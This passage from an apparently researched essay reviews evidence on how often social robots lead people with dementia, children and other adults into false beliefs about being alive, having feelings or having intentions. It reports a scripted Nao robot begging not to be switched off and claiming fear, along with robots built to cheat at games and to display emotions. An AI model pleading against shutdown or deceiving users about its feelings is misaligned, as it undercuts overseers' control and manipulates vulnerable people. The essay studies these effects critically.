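- Whether the robot caused or sustained the belief, which requires knowing what she thought before and what similar people think if they do not meet the robot.
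- Whether the belief is false, given what the robot can do and how it works.
- When she holds the belief, since Wang and colleagues describe a person with dementia who recognised a robot cat as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others.

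## How often people with dementia and children are fooled

Researchers who study people with dementia have seldom collected evidence of this kind. They mostly watch people with a robot, or ask staff and relatives about them, and describe what the people said and did. Wang and colleagues reviewed studies like these to find out whether social robots deceive people with dementia. They searched six databases for papers from the previous ten years, found 991 results and read 81 papers in full. They excluded 36 for not describing how people with dementia reacted to the robot, and 19 for other reasons, such as poor quality. The remaining 26 studies included 558 participants with dementia.

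These studies have little else in common. The smallest had two participants and the largest 138. Some people spent up to five minutes with a robot, while others had one on their ward for nine months. The researchers used 21 different robots, more than half of them animal-like. Only 14 studies reported how severe the participants' dementia was, and 57% of the people they classified had a mild form. Several studies suggest that people in the later stages are easier to fool, so a result from one group may not hold for another.

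### Six patterns of response

Wang and colleagues found six patterns in how people with dementia responded to robots:

- They attributed biological traits to robots. One person called an unresponsive robot dog "dead, poor old sod".
- They gave robots a gender or an age.
- They credited robots with mental states. Two people disagreed about whether Furby, a furry toy robot, was laughing because one of them was tickling it or because of her face.
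- They gave robots social roles, such as pet, child or student.
- They felt sorry for robots and looked after them. Some asked about feeding a robot cat, letting it out or emptying its litter tray.
- They went back and forth about whether a robot was a machine or a living thing.

Most of these responses are weak evidence of a false belief, because people without dementia also feel sorry for robots and call them "he". One person told Paro "I love you" while scratching its tummy, and remarked that its batteries were there. Feeding a robot real food is stronger evidence, because someone who was only pretending could use an empty spoon. A carer recalled a woman on a puréed diet who enjoyed feeding a robot cat.

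The participant who treated a robot as a student was talking to a person, because the robot, Telenoid, relays the voice of a human operator. The researchers had explained this twice before the conversation, but the participant had severe dementia and may not have understood.

### What staff say about the robot

A resident's false belief may come from the staff rather than the robot. The participant who seemed to check a crying robot's nappy was one of 21 people in a study of Hiro, a soft baby robot. Staff and an experimenter carried Hiro into each person's room and treated it like a human baby. They also asked people to look after "this baby" while they were busy. Another participant, who thought Hiro was crying from hunger, said, "I can't breastfeed him." These people may have been trusting what a carer had told them, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect came from that and how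 much from the crying.

Only seven of the 26 studies describe how the robot was introduced. In four of them, staff or researchers said plainly that it was a robot. Hiro's study is another of the seven, and in the other two the introductions varied or left open what it was. Thirteen studies report what staff, relatives or researchers said about the robot later. In eight, they explained what it was or what it did, and in five they kept up the illusion that it was alive. Some studies report both.

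For example, a member of staff told a hospital patient called Max that Paro was a robot with sensors in its whiskers. But staff also gave him some encouragement to believe, wrongly, that it had feelings, by telling him that it seemed to like him and was looking right at him. After Paro had cooed and looked at him a few times, Max announced, "Yes, you like me."

None of the 26 studies mentions a debriefing, in which researchers could have asked people what they had thought the robot was.

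In *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues interviewed 93 people who worked at 13 Swedish nursing homes, and about two-thirds of the interviews covered robots. Staff reported that residents often took robot cats and dogs for real animals. A few staff always explained that the animals were robots, but residents with poor short-term memory might need the same explanation several times a day. Many others played along. At one home, staff even gently tossed a robot cat into a resident's lap so that it seemed to have jumped there.

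One of their stories is unusually good evidence that a resident had a false belief. Someone handed the resident a robot cat as if it were alive. The resident petted it, noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. When the resident realised it was not a real animal, they were upset and asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" This would be a strange reaction from someone who had been playing along. However, the nurse who told the story heard it from a colleague, and the resident seems to have blamed the staff rather than the cat.

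### The studies that come closest to a count

Sofia Thunberg spent nine months studying a robot cat at a dementia care home in Motala, Sweden. According to Linköping University (2024), staff were careful to tell anyone who asked that it was not a real cat, but the illusion was strong. Wang and colleagues list 17 participants for her research, which also covered a robot dog. Carers told her that most residents understood that the robot was not a real animal, but often changed their minds when it moved. Three women "adopted" the cat on the same day, each thinking it was hers. "Most" is about as close as this research gets to a proportion, and it is the carers' impression. It also doesn't show how many of the residents who usually understood that the robot was not real were mistaken at some point.

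Christine Gustafsson's team gave a robot cat to four people with severe dementia for seven weeks, and carers presented it as a robot. One of the four, mentioned earlier, took the cat for a real one only on some days, depending partly on its purring and breathing. Hannah Bradwell's team ran two larger studies, with 26 and 83 participants. Some people in the second study noticed that a robot dog was the wrong size and weight but found it more realistic when it turned its head. The review doesn't report how many people in either study took a robot for a living animal.

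In *Robot companion cats for people at home with dementia*, Pike, Picking and Cunningham (2021) offered 12 people a robot cat that meows, purrs and rolls over. Four people refused it and two died before they could contribute. Relatives did much of the talking in the interviews about the other six.

One of the six knew the cat was not real but said its purr calmed her. Another had seen where the batteries went but seemed to forget at once. She asked about feeding the cat and letting it out, and put it to bed on the sofa at night. When the researcher reminded her that it ran on batteries, she accepted this without question. A third woman kept asking whether the cat was all right when it meowed, so her family switched it off.

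The remaining three are harder to interpret. Two of them talked to the cat affectionately. The third used to wander the streets at night looking for her real cat, which was ginger, so her daughter asked for a ginger robot. The mother became more settled in the evenings, perhaps because she thought her cat was at home or because she had company. On a cautious reading, the robot fooled one of the six, but it may have fooled as many as five.

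*Pet-Robot or Appliance?* (Marchetti, Grimme and colleagues, 2022) reported a clearer result with Sanne, a prototype floor-cleaning robot that looks like a cartoon cat. The researchers filmed Sanne at a Danish care home and analysed 37 scenes involving 30 residents with dementia. They concluded that most of the residents who interacted with Sanne clearly understood that it was a machine. Ten residents tried to lure it closer as they would a real cat, but some of those who petted it also knocked on its head or tried to pick it up by the ears. Residents readily accepted Sanne when staff introduced it as a floor cleaner. They were more sceptical when staff called it a cat, and one woman objected that it was "a fake cat".

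Short quotations from the recordings can also leave out important context. As an example of empathy, Wang and colleagues quote a resident telling Sanne that she feels bad for it because it has to be inside a shell. A few minutes earlier in the transcript, the same woman knocked on Sanne's head and said, laughing, "You can't really feel that, can you?" Her later remark therefore sounds more like part of a game.

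Sanne may have fooled few people because it has a hard body, runs on wheels and looks like a cartoon. A furry robot cat that purrs in someone's lap could fool more. The studies of Sanne and of robot cats also differ in how ill the participants were and what staff told them.

### Asking residents directly

In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, researchers put two Paros on a table and asked children and older residents whether these were living things, baby seals or robots. The review doesn't report their answers. For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, researchers spent about 100 hours in five Swedish care homes and recorded conversations with 15 residents. Some residents treated the robot animals as alive, some treated them as objects, and others placed them somewhere in between.

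When a carer showed a robot cat to a resident called Elisabeth, she looked astonished and asked, "Is it alive?" The carer did not say. After exploring the cat for a while, Elisabeth asked whether it peed indoors, and the carer assured her that "he" did not. This was true, but it would also be true of a live, house-trained cat. Elisabeth's first question suggests that she was unsure whether the cat was alive, which a study that recorded only how she stroked it would not have shown.

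The same researchers found that residents could enjoy a robot they thought was fake and fear one they thought was real. Whether a resident enjoys a robot is therefore a poor guide to what she believes about it. Customer reviews are also a poor guide to belief. In *The Usability and Impact of a Low-Cost Pet Robot for Older Adults*, 500 of 1,327 reviews of a robot cat describe activities such as petting it or talking to it, but people do these things whether or not they think the cat is alive.

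### Why these studies do not give a rate

The review does not establish what share of the 558 participants a robot deceived. Its six patterns classify remarks and actions rather than people, so one resident could supply examples of all six and others none. Most of the examples also come from carers, relatives or researchers, who had to guess what a participant was thinking. Wang and colleagues left out papers that did not describe people's reactions, so their selection may favour studies in which the reactions were striking.

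Whether a person is fooled can also change from day to day. Suppose ten residents each mistake a robot cat for a real one on one day out of ten, each on a different day. A researcher who visits for one day will find that the cat fools 10% of them, but one who stays for all ten days will find that it fools everybody. Both figures are correct, so a rate means little without the period it covers.

The success condition also requires the robot to have caused or sustained the belief. Redmalm and colleagues met a woman whose robot cat had been permanently switched off by staff. She praised it for being calm and never making a fuss, and she kept food and water for it in her room. Its shape and fur may have convinced her, but its behaviour cannot have, and an ordinary stuffed cat might have had the same effect, as baby dolls do with some people. Movement seems to have made a difference to the residents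 in Motala. To find out how many false beliefs movement accounts for, researchers would have to give some residents a working robot and others the same robot switched off, introduce both in the same way, and ask each resident about it on several days.

The studies show that robots, often with help from staff, have led some people with dementia to believe they were with a living animal or a baby. There is less evidence about people who know that a robot is a machine but think it is fond of them. Max may be one of them, but he was laughing and holding up his hand for a high five, so he may have been joking.

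### Robovie and the closet

Researchers can question most children at greater length. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) questioned 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, for *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. Each child first met Robovie, a robot that talked about an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that it didn't matter to Robovie. Robovie said that this hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark closet.

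Another experimenter then interviewed the child for 50 minutes. The table gives the percentage at each age who clearly agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| Robovie was interested in the aquarium | 90% | 73% | 63% | 76% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% | 64% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
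| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Stopping Robovie's turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| Robovie should be paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |

The 15-year-olds were more sceptical than the younger children. Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of the 15-year-olds still thought of Robovie as having a mind. The teenagers' answers about intelligence and interest fit this claim, but fewer than half said that Robovie could be sad or had feelings. The study had no adult group, so we can't tell whether scepticism keeps growing with age.

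On fairness, the children placed Robovie between a person and a thing. Nearly all of them said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, and all said it would be fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning. To pass, a child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was something like unfairness or harm to Robovie. For Robovie, 31% passed, compared with 74% for a person.

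These questions improve on some from earlier research. In a study of the robot dog Aibo, 76% of children gave answers that the researchers interpreted as attributing moral standing to it, but two of the five questions were about throwing it away or destroying it. Kahn and colleagues point out that a child might also object to destroying an expensive computer. Concern for expensive property is a less likely reason for a child to say that ending a turn early was unfair to Robovie.

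The least disputable false belief in the study was about who controlled Robovie, not about its feelings. Robovie had a hidden operator, as in other Wizard of Oz studies. At the end of the interview, the researchers told each child that another child thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. Although this invited them to agree, 81% said no. The 15-year-olds did no better than the 9-year-olds. Because a person was helping to control Robovie, it is also harder to say that children were simply wrong to find it intelligent.

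### Belief, pretence and "half living"

Kahn and colleagues consider the objection that the children were only pretending, which they associate with a 2008 talk by Clark. They reply that the children mostly kept to their views throughout a long interview, even when pressed to explain them, and that the children's behavior with Robovie matched what they said about it. These replies don't rule out pretending, since children can keep up a game for an hour and act consistently within it.

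Their third reply is better. In an unpublished 2010 dissertation, Rachel Severson asked children aged 7 and 10 about several things, including the robot dinosaur Pleo and a stuffed dog. If a child said, for instance, that one of them could feel, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Children admitted to pretending about things like the stuffed dog, but those who credited Pleo with social and moral qualities said they were not pretending.

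Severson's result is good evidence that some children literally believe that a robot can feel. Clark and Fischer could answer that a theatregoer does not have to pretend that Hamlet is sad, because he is sad in the play. But the same reasoning would apply to the stuffed dog, and the children's answers about the dog did reveal pretence. The evidence would be stronger if someone had asked the children who met Robovie the same question.

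Kahn and colleagues also suggest that robots may belong to a new category. One of the 38% who would not say whether Robovie was a living being described it as "half living, half not". They compare their question to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow, to which someone might reasonably answer neither or both.

This suggestion is compatible with some of the children holding false beliefs about Robovie. A child who thinks that Robovie is half alive has a false belief if she means it literally, since Robovie does not grow or feed itself. But a child who rejects both answers because neither seems to fit may not be mistaken. The 38% probably include children of both kinds.

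Some children as young as four distinguish being alive from having feelings. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Jipson and Gelman in which 4- and 5-year-olds rarely attributed biological properties to a robot dog but did attribute psychological ones.

Children can mean different things by "feelings". One child said that Robovie could have expectations and feel "slightly unfulfilled" if it didn't get its way, and that this was part of what sadness is. A robot could have a goal and register that it had failed to reach it, so this child may have been less mistaken than one who thought that Robovie was miserable in the dark. The 60% who said that Robovie had feelings therefore probably include many children with a false belief, but the figure doesn't measure how many.

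### More recent robots

Later research adds to the Robovie study but has not replaced it. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (2025) summarises earlier findings that children aged 2 to 12 readily attribute mental states, emotions and intentions to humanlike robots. Younger children respond more to a robot's social cues and see it as more sociable, which fits the age differences in the Robovie study.

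A robot can also mislead children about what it can do. *Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children* (2025) describes Robert Robot, a simple LEGO robot that asked children to build things for it but could not understand speech. Because its voice sounded human, children answered it and expected a reply. They often banged on the side of its head or poked its eyes. Their frustration is good evidence that they thought it could hear them, because a child who was only pretending would have had no reason to be annoyed.

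Children can also be right about a robot's abilities. *ELLA* (2026) reports on a robot that uses generative AI to help young children learn language at home. The robot tilted during conversations, and one child, Helen, came to rely on this movement. When a loose cable stopped the motors, she began repeating her answers because she wasn't sure whether the robot had heard her. She had learned what the movement normally meant, so in this case a lifelike gesture seems to have informed rather than misled her.

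Research on chatbots without bodies gives some idea of how children might think about robots that run on language models. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review, identifies eight studies in which children knew that the chatbot was a machine but suspended disbelief to play with it. In 12 studies, children explained technical failures by attributing human traits or inner states to the chatbot. They may have been mistaken about why it failed, or just using a convenient way of talking, as an adult might when saying that a printer is in a bad mood.

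The usual questionnaires may not show whether a child has been fooled. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) uses a 25-item questionnaire about whether something can see and hear, feel happy or sad, want things, pretend, and understand. A higher total means the child attributes more mental states to it. But a robot with a camera and a microphone can see and hear in some sense, and one with a language model may understand in some sense. A child could therefore get a fairly high score without believing anything clearly false, so researchers studying deception need the answers about emotions separately.

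The figures for Robovie may be too high or too low for the robots of 2026. A language model can now provide the kind of conversation that once needed a hidden operator, so the study is more relevant to real robots than it was in 2012. But many children now talk to machines long before they are nine, and familiarity may change what they believe. *Children's lying behaviour in interactions with personified robots* (Serras Pereira, Nijs and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which children who had experience with robots tended to call them intelligent but not alive, while those with little or no experience also credited them with life and emotions. A child who has used a chatbot for years might be quicker to see that a robot's protests are only words, or might have become used to confiding in machines.

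## How often other adults are fooled

Adults without dementia can usually say what they believe about a robot and explain what they meant, so it should be easier to find out whether it has fooled them, but researchers seldom ask them directly. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that many studies examine how people attribute mental states to robots, but few investigate whether people believe these states exist. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and the figures range from about 20% to 80%, depending on what the researchers counted.

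### Surveys and expectations

In May 2026, 68% of 1,000 Americans agreed at least somewhat "that non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings", according to Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026). Another 20% were neutral and 12% disagreed. But someone who thinks dogs have feelings and robots don't could agree with this statement, so we can infer little more than that the 12% who disagreed do not think robots have feelings.

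Questions about robots alone can be ambiguous too. GFU's *Binary hearts* (2025) surveyed about 4,200 owners of household robots in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, roughly half of whom answered about a robot vacuum cleaner or mop. They responded to statements such as that the robot has its own personality, that it feels like a member of the family, and that it "understands me". An owner might say her vacuum cleaner has a personality because it gets stuck under the same radiator every day. If she says it feels like one of the family, she is describing her own feelings, and she is probably right about them. Only the last statement clearly credits the robot with a mental ability, but she might agree with it just because the voice control works.

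Adults also doubt some of what robots say about themselves. *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots* (Sakamoto, Uchida and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people have trouble crediting robots with opinions based on experience. For example, they may not believe a robot that says a cake is delicious, because robots do not normally eat. In the paper's own survey, each participant watched a seven-second video of either a lifelike android or a small, mechanical-looking robot, then rated how well it could understand 90 things, such as the enjoyment of food. The ratings depended on how far people thought the robot could see, hear, touch, taste and smell. This was true of both robots, whether the researchers said that AI or a human operator controlled them.

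People seem to consider what a robot could have experienced before they accept its opinions. This should protect them from some false claims, but a robot's maker could also exploit it. Sakamoto and colleagues mention a study in which people found a robot's remarks about food more credible if it had mimed eating.

In *Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues tested whether adults expect a robot to show theory of mind, the ability that the intention argument says robots lack. They showed 60 adults a video of Nao, the small humanoid robot, watching a version of the Sally-Anne scene. A woman puts a ball under a cup and leaves, and someone else moves it under a bag. The researchers stopped the video and asked participants where the robot would expect the woman to look. Forty-five (75%) expected the robot to give the right answer.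 The robot was following a script, which had it give the wrong answer in about half of the videos.

With only two possible answers, people who guessed would have been right half the time. Others may have expected a rehearsed demonstration, since people who film robots often want to show them at their best. But participants who then saw the robot give the right answer rated it much higher on statements such as that it "can figure out what people think". Those who meant this literally were wrong about what the robot could do. Participants who saw the right answer did not rate the robot as significantly more lifelike than the others did, so a scripted answer can apparently make a robot seem perceptive even if it doesn't make it seem more lifelike.

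### Eight sessions with Pepper

Most studies of adults involve a single brief encounter, but Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, followed older people for several weeks to find out whether a robot's displays of emotion deceived them. They recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages. They excluded two who scored low on a cognitive test, and one other did not finish. They analysed the results of the remaining 14, who were aged 61 to 90.

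Each participant met Pepper, a humanoid robot, twice a week for four weeks. It talked for five to eight minutes about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds, while an experimenter prompted it to continue at the right moments. In the emotional version, Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger gestures when it was supposed to be happy, and did the opposite when it was supposed to be sad. Ten participants had four sessions with this version and four with a neutral one, in either order. The other four met only the neutral version.

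According to van Maris and colleagues, emotional deception could occur when a user believes that a robot really experiences the emotions it displays. They thought it best to measure deception indirectly, with questionnaires on how people accepted and perceived the robot, Pepper, and did not ask participants whether it felt anything. If people found the emotional Pepper more intelligent, for instance, or more of a social being, it might have deceived them.

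The ten people who met both versions of Pepper rated it higher on social presence than the four who met only the neutral one (p = 0.046). However, those ten people's ratings after the emotional sessions did not differ significantly from their ratings after the neutral ones on any scale. The second comparison is more informative because it compares people with themselves rather than with four of their neighbours. The questionnaires also had 13 scales. If the scales were independent and Pepper's emotions made no difference, there would still be about a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of a significant difference on at least one of them.

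The researchers measured attachment with nine statements, including "I have feelings for Pepper". Most participants scored low or medium, and their scores did not change significantly over time. Two scored high from the first measurement on. Four people said they would miss Pepper, including two who had scored low on attachment.

After the study, the researchers defined emotional deception and asked participants whether Pepper had been emotionally deceptive. Three of the 14 (21%) said yes, and all three found it acceptable. These answers don't measure how many participants Pepper fooled. Someone who believed that Pepper was happy to see her should have answered no, because she would have thought its display was accurate. Those who answered yes must have realised, at least by then, that the display was misleading. Like the people who judged Rosero and colleagues' stories, they were assessing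 the robot's behaviour rather than reporting a false belief of their own.

The explanations are more useful than the count. Most of those who answered no said they thought of Pepper as a machine or a tool. One said, "I realize it is a machine, therefore I do not find it deceptive". This suggests that Pepper fooled few or none of them about its feelings. But a sample of 14 is too small to show that such mistakes are rare. Even if Pepper fooled nobody, the rate among similar people could be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Pepper also gave them little opportunity to be misled about its feelings, because it was lecturing on ancient monuments and van Maris and colleagues had deliberately kept its displays of emotion mild.

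### Robots that cheat

A user may also be wrong about whether a robot has intentions. Terada and Ito (2011), in *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, had people play Daruma-san ga Koronda with a robot. In this Japanese children's game, one player chants with their back turned while the others creep closer, then turns round to catch anyone still moving. The researchers wanted players to think the robot was unintelligent and could not chant or move quickly. When its behaviour unexpectedly changed, players felt that it had deceived them.

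Terada and Ito treat this impression as a strong sign that players thought the robot had intentions. They argue in *HAI for Deceiving People* (2011) that when something behaves unexpectedly, we see that our way of understanding it has failed, so we look for an intention to explain what it did.

The game could give a player two false beliefs. She may at first believe that the robot is slow. If she does, the researchers have deceived her in the traditional sense, because they designed its behaviour to make her think so. She loses this belief when the robot surprises her. She may then believe that the robot had been planning to trick her, which is false if it only followed a program with no such goal. But feeling deceived does not prove that she believes the robot had a plan. A driver who runs out of petrol when the gauge shows a quarter of a tank may feel cheated without thinking that the gauge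 planned to trick him.

Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues at Yale looked for signs of perceived intent in a different game, rock-paper-scissors, played by a humanoid robot called Nico. In *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, Hart describes a control version in which Nico played 20 rounds and another in which it cheated on three of them by claiming to have won when it had lost. In a further version, it cheated by changing its hand to a winning gesture.

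Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) report in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* that people said more to the cheating robots than to the fair one, and attributed more agency to the robot that changed its hand than to the one that only claimed victory. Changing its hand to beat the player's makes a robot look as though it knows the result and wants to change it, while a false claim could easily be a mistake in recognising the player's gesture. In a study by Litoiu and colleagues, people were more likely to see a robot as an agent if it cheated to win than if it cheated to lose or tie.

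Yasuda and colleagues tested whether other bad behaviour had the same effect. They had 80 people play 30 rounds each against Nao, which a hidden operator controlled. With 20 of the participants, the robot responded to its first two losses between rounds 11 and 20 by changing its hand and announcing that it had won. After the same losses, it swore at another 20, told another 20 that they "still suck at this game", and told the rest that it needed to stretch its hand.

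Afterwards, participants described the robot in writing. Two coders, who did not know which version each participant had seen, looked for remarks that credited it with beliefs, intentions or desires. The test statistics imply that they found such remarks from either 14 or 16 of the 20 people the robot had cheated (at least 70%), compared with either 4 or 6 of those who saw it stretch its hand. Swearing and insults drew strong reactions, often laughter, but did not significantly affect these descriptions.

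The robot had no goal of winning, so anyone who literally believed it wanted to win was mistaken. But one of the remarks that counted, "The robot rigged the game in his own favor", could be a figure of speech. Cheating did have an effect, but the 70% probably includes some people who, if asked, would have said the robot was only following a program.

Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, asked for a rating instead. They analysed answers from 179 adults who had watched videos of a player called Kevin in a game of Battleship. Kevin was a man for some participants and a robot for others. In one video he played honestly, and in the other he moved a ship out of the way of a shot. Participants rated his "intentionality" from 1 to 7:

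| | Honest | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Human Kevin | 5.02 | 5.81 |
| Robot Kevin | 4.91 | 5.29 |

The honest robot scored almost as high for intentionality as the honest man, which would be remarkable if these ratings measured belief in a mind. Ullman and colleagues warn that the question may have confused people. Participants also rated the robot as more intelligent than the man, possibly because they compared each with others of its kind. A robot that is clever for a robot could then score higher than a man of average intelligence. Participants may have rated intentionality the same way.

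### A robot that asks to stay on

People might treat a robot differently if they believe it is frightened. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) tested this with 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with the robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden operator chose Nao's replies from a script. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. An experimenter then said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot."

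The robot begged 43 of the participants not to switch it off and said it was scared that it would not get light again. Thirteen of them (30%) left it on, compared with one of the other 42, who heard no objection. Whether the robot had been friendly or businesslike beforehand did not significantly affect this decision.

The 14 people who left it on could give more than one reason:

- Eight felt sorry for the robot because it had said it was afraid.
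- Six did not want to act against its will.
- Three said that they had a free choice.
- Two wondered whether it would go on interacting with them.
- Two were afraid of doing something wrong.
- One was surprised by its objection.

The robot spoke of its fear only when it objected, so the eight people who felt sorry for it were 19% of those who heard the objection. Some of them may have believed it really was afraid. One man explained that a good person would not want to make "anything or anyone" experience fear, which would be an odd reason if he thought the robot could not feel any. But others may have pitied it as they would pity a character in a film. Leaving it on also did them no harm, since the experimenter came back a few minutes later, so they had no reason to stop playing along.

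Some of the 30 people who switched off the objecting robot may still have believed that it was frightened. They might have thought that its fear was a small matter, or that the experimenter wanted them to switch it off. On average, participants rated the announcement near the middle of a scale from "request" to "free choice".

How the experimenter gives the instruction may matter a good deal. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck in which a talking, cat-like robot begged for its life while a scientist made participants turn it off. All of them eventually did. The robots and procedures also differed in other ways, and the two results don't show that Nao fooled 30% of people and the cat fooled none.

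Horstmann and colleagues also measured how long people hesitated before switching the robot off. They took 10.0 seconds on average if it objected and 4.7 seconds if it did not. Those who heard an objection from the businesslike robot took 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for the friendly one. If people hesitated because they thought the robot had feelings, they should have hesitated longer with the friendly robot, which had been talking about its feelings all along. The researchers suggest that people were trying to make sense of an emotional outburst from a robot that had shown no emotion until then. People can hesitate out of surprise in this way without concluding anything about whether the robot has feelings.

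### Why the figures differ

Many of the people whom these studies counted could have been free of any false belief:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share | How someone who was not fooled could be included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Expecting a scripted robot to pass a false-belief test | 75% | By guessing, or by expecting a rehearsed demonstration |
| Yasuda and colleagues | Describing a cheating robot as having beliefs, intentions or desires | 70% or 80% | By using "it wanted to win" as a figure of speech |
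| Verasight | Agreeing that animals, nature or robots experience feelings | 68% | By thinking of dogs |
| Horstmann and colleagues | Leaving an objecting robot switched on | 30% | By wanting to see what it would do next |
| van Maris and colleagues | Calling Pepper emotionally deceptive | 21% | By realising that its emotions were not real |

The studies also concern different beliefs. People tend to credit robots with agency more readily than with feelings, so we should not expect the share who think a robot meant to cheat to match the share who think it was afraid. *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, a review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, found that researchers vary considerably in how they describe mental-state attribution and in the theories and methods they use. Galvez and Hanono (2024) examined 501 papers for valid and reliable questionnaires about robots' minds and included only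 11. They found no standard questionnaire, and the existing ones usually measure mental-state attribution only in connection with something else.

Indirect measures are especially misleading if few people are fooled. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people believe a robot is afraid and all 10 leave it on, while a fifth of the other 90 leave it on because they are curious or unsure what to do. Then 28 people leave the robot on, but only 10 of them believe it is afraid. When most people are non-believers, even a small share of them can outnumber the believers.

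What people feel during an encounter may also differ from what they know. In *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?*, Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues told participants either that a program controlled a robot or that a person did. Two-thirds felt they were interacting with the robot rather than a human behind it, and they enjoyed it just as much whichever explanation they had heard. Some people who had been told about the operator evidently still felt they were dealing with the robot, so a question about that feeling would not have shown who they believed was in control.

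Brain imaging results differ from the written descriptions. The review *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a study in which brain areas associated with thinking about other minds became active when people interacted with a human partner, but not with a robot or a computer program. This fits the idea that people can talk about a robot's intentions without thinking of it as they think of a person. But the participants may still have believed that the robot had a simpler kind of mind.

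### People who use robots now

Most of these results, like the figures for Robovie, may be too high or too low for robots that run on language models. Such a robot can answer an unexpected question about its fears, and its answers may be more convincing than Nao's single plea. But it may also tell anyone who asks that it has no fears.

Surveys of chatbot users offer a comparison, although a chatbot has no face or body. TweakTown's *Most people believe AIs like ChatGPT have some kind of 'consciousness'* describes research in which most people apparently credited chatbots with "some degree of consciousness", which could mean anything from a faint suspicion of awareness to belief in a mind like our own. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. Rainie and Husser (2026) directed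 the survey, for which YouGov questioned 1,000 such users in May. A third considered their AI a friend, and 39%, equivalent to about one American adult in ten, said that it "understands me better than most people".

Not all of these people are mistaken. A language model can keep track of what a user has told it and give apt advice, which is understanding in some sense, and it may do this better than the people the user knows. Users' comments also show that such answers reveal little about belief. One user told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that AI was "completely aware of who I am". Another said that it "has no real thoughts or feelings", but relied on it for their social needs because illness had left them isolated.

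Adults without dementia can form false beliefs about what a present-day robot can do, even from a short video, and many will describe a robot as having intentions after playing a game with it. A few probably come to believe that a robot has feelings, though this is harder to establish from their remarks or from a decision to leave it switched on. The evidence does not show what percentage of people who own a social robot in 2026 believe that it is fond of them.

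Owners may also differ from the people in these experiments. They bought their robot or accepted it as a gift, and some live alone with it. After two years, an owner may have forgotten that the robot's greeting is a recording, or may have heard it so often that she no longer pays attention to it.
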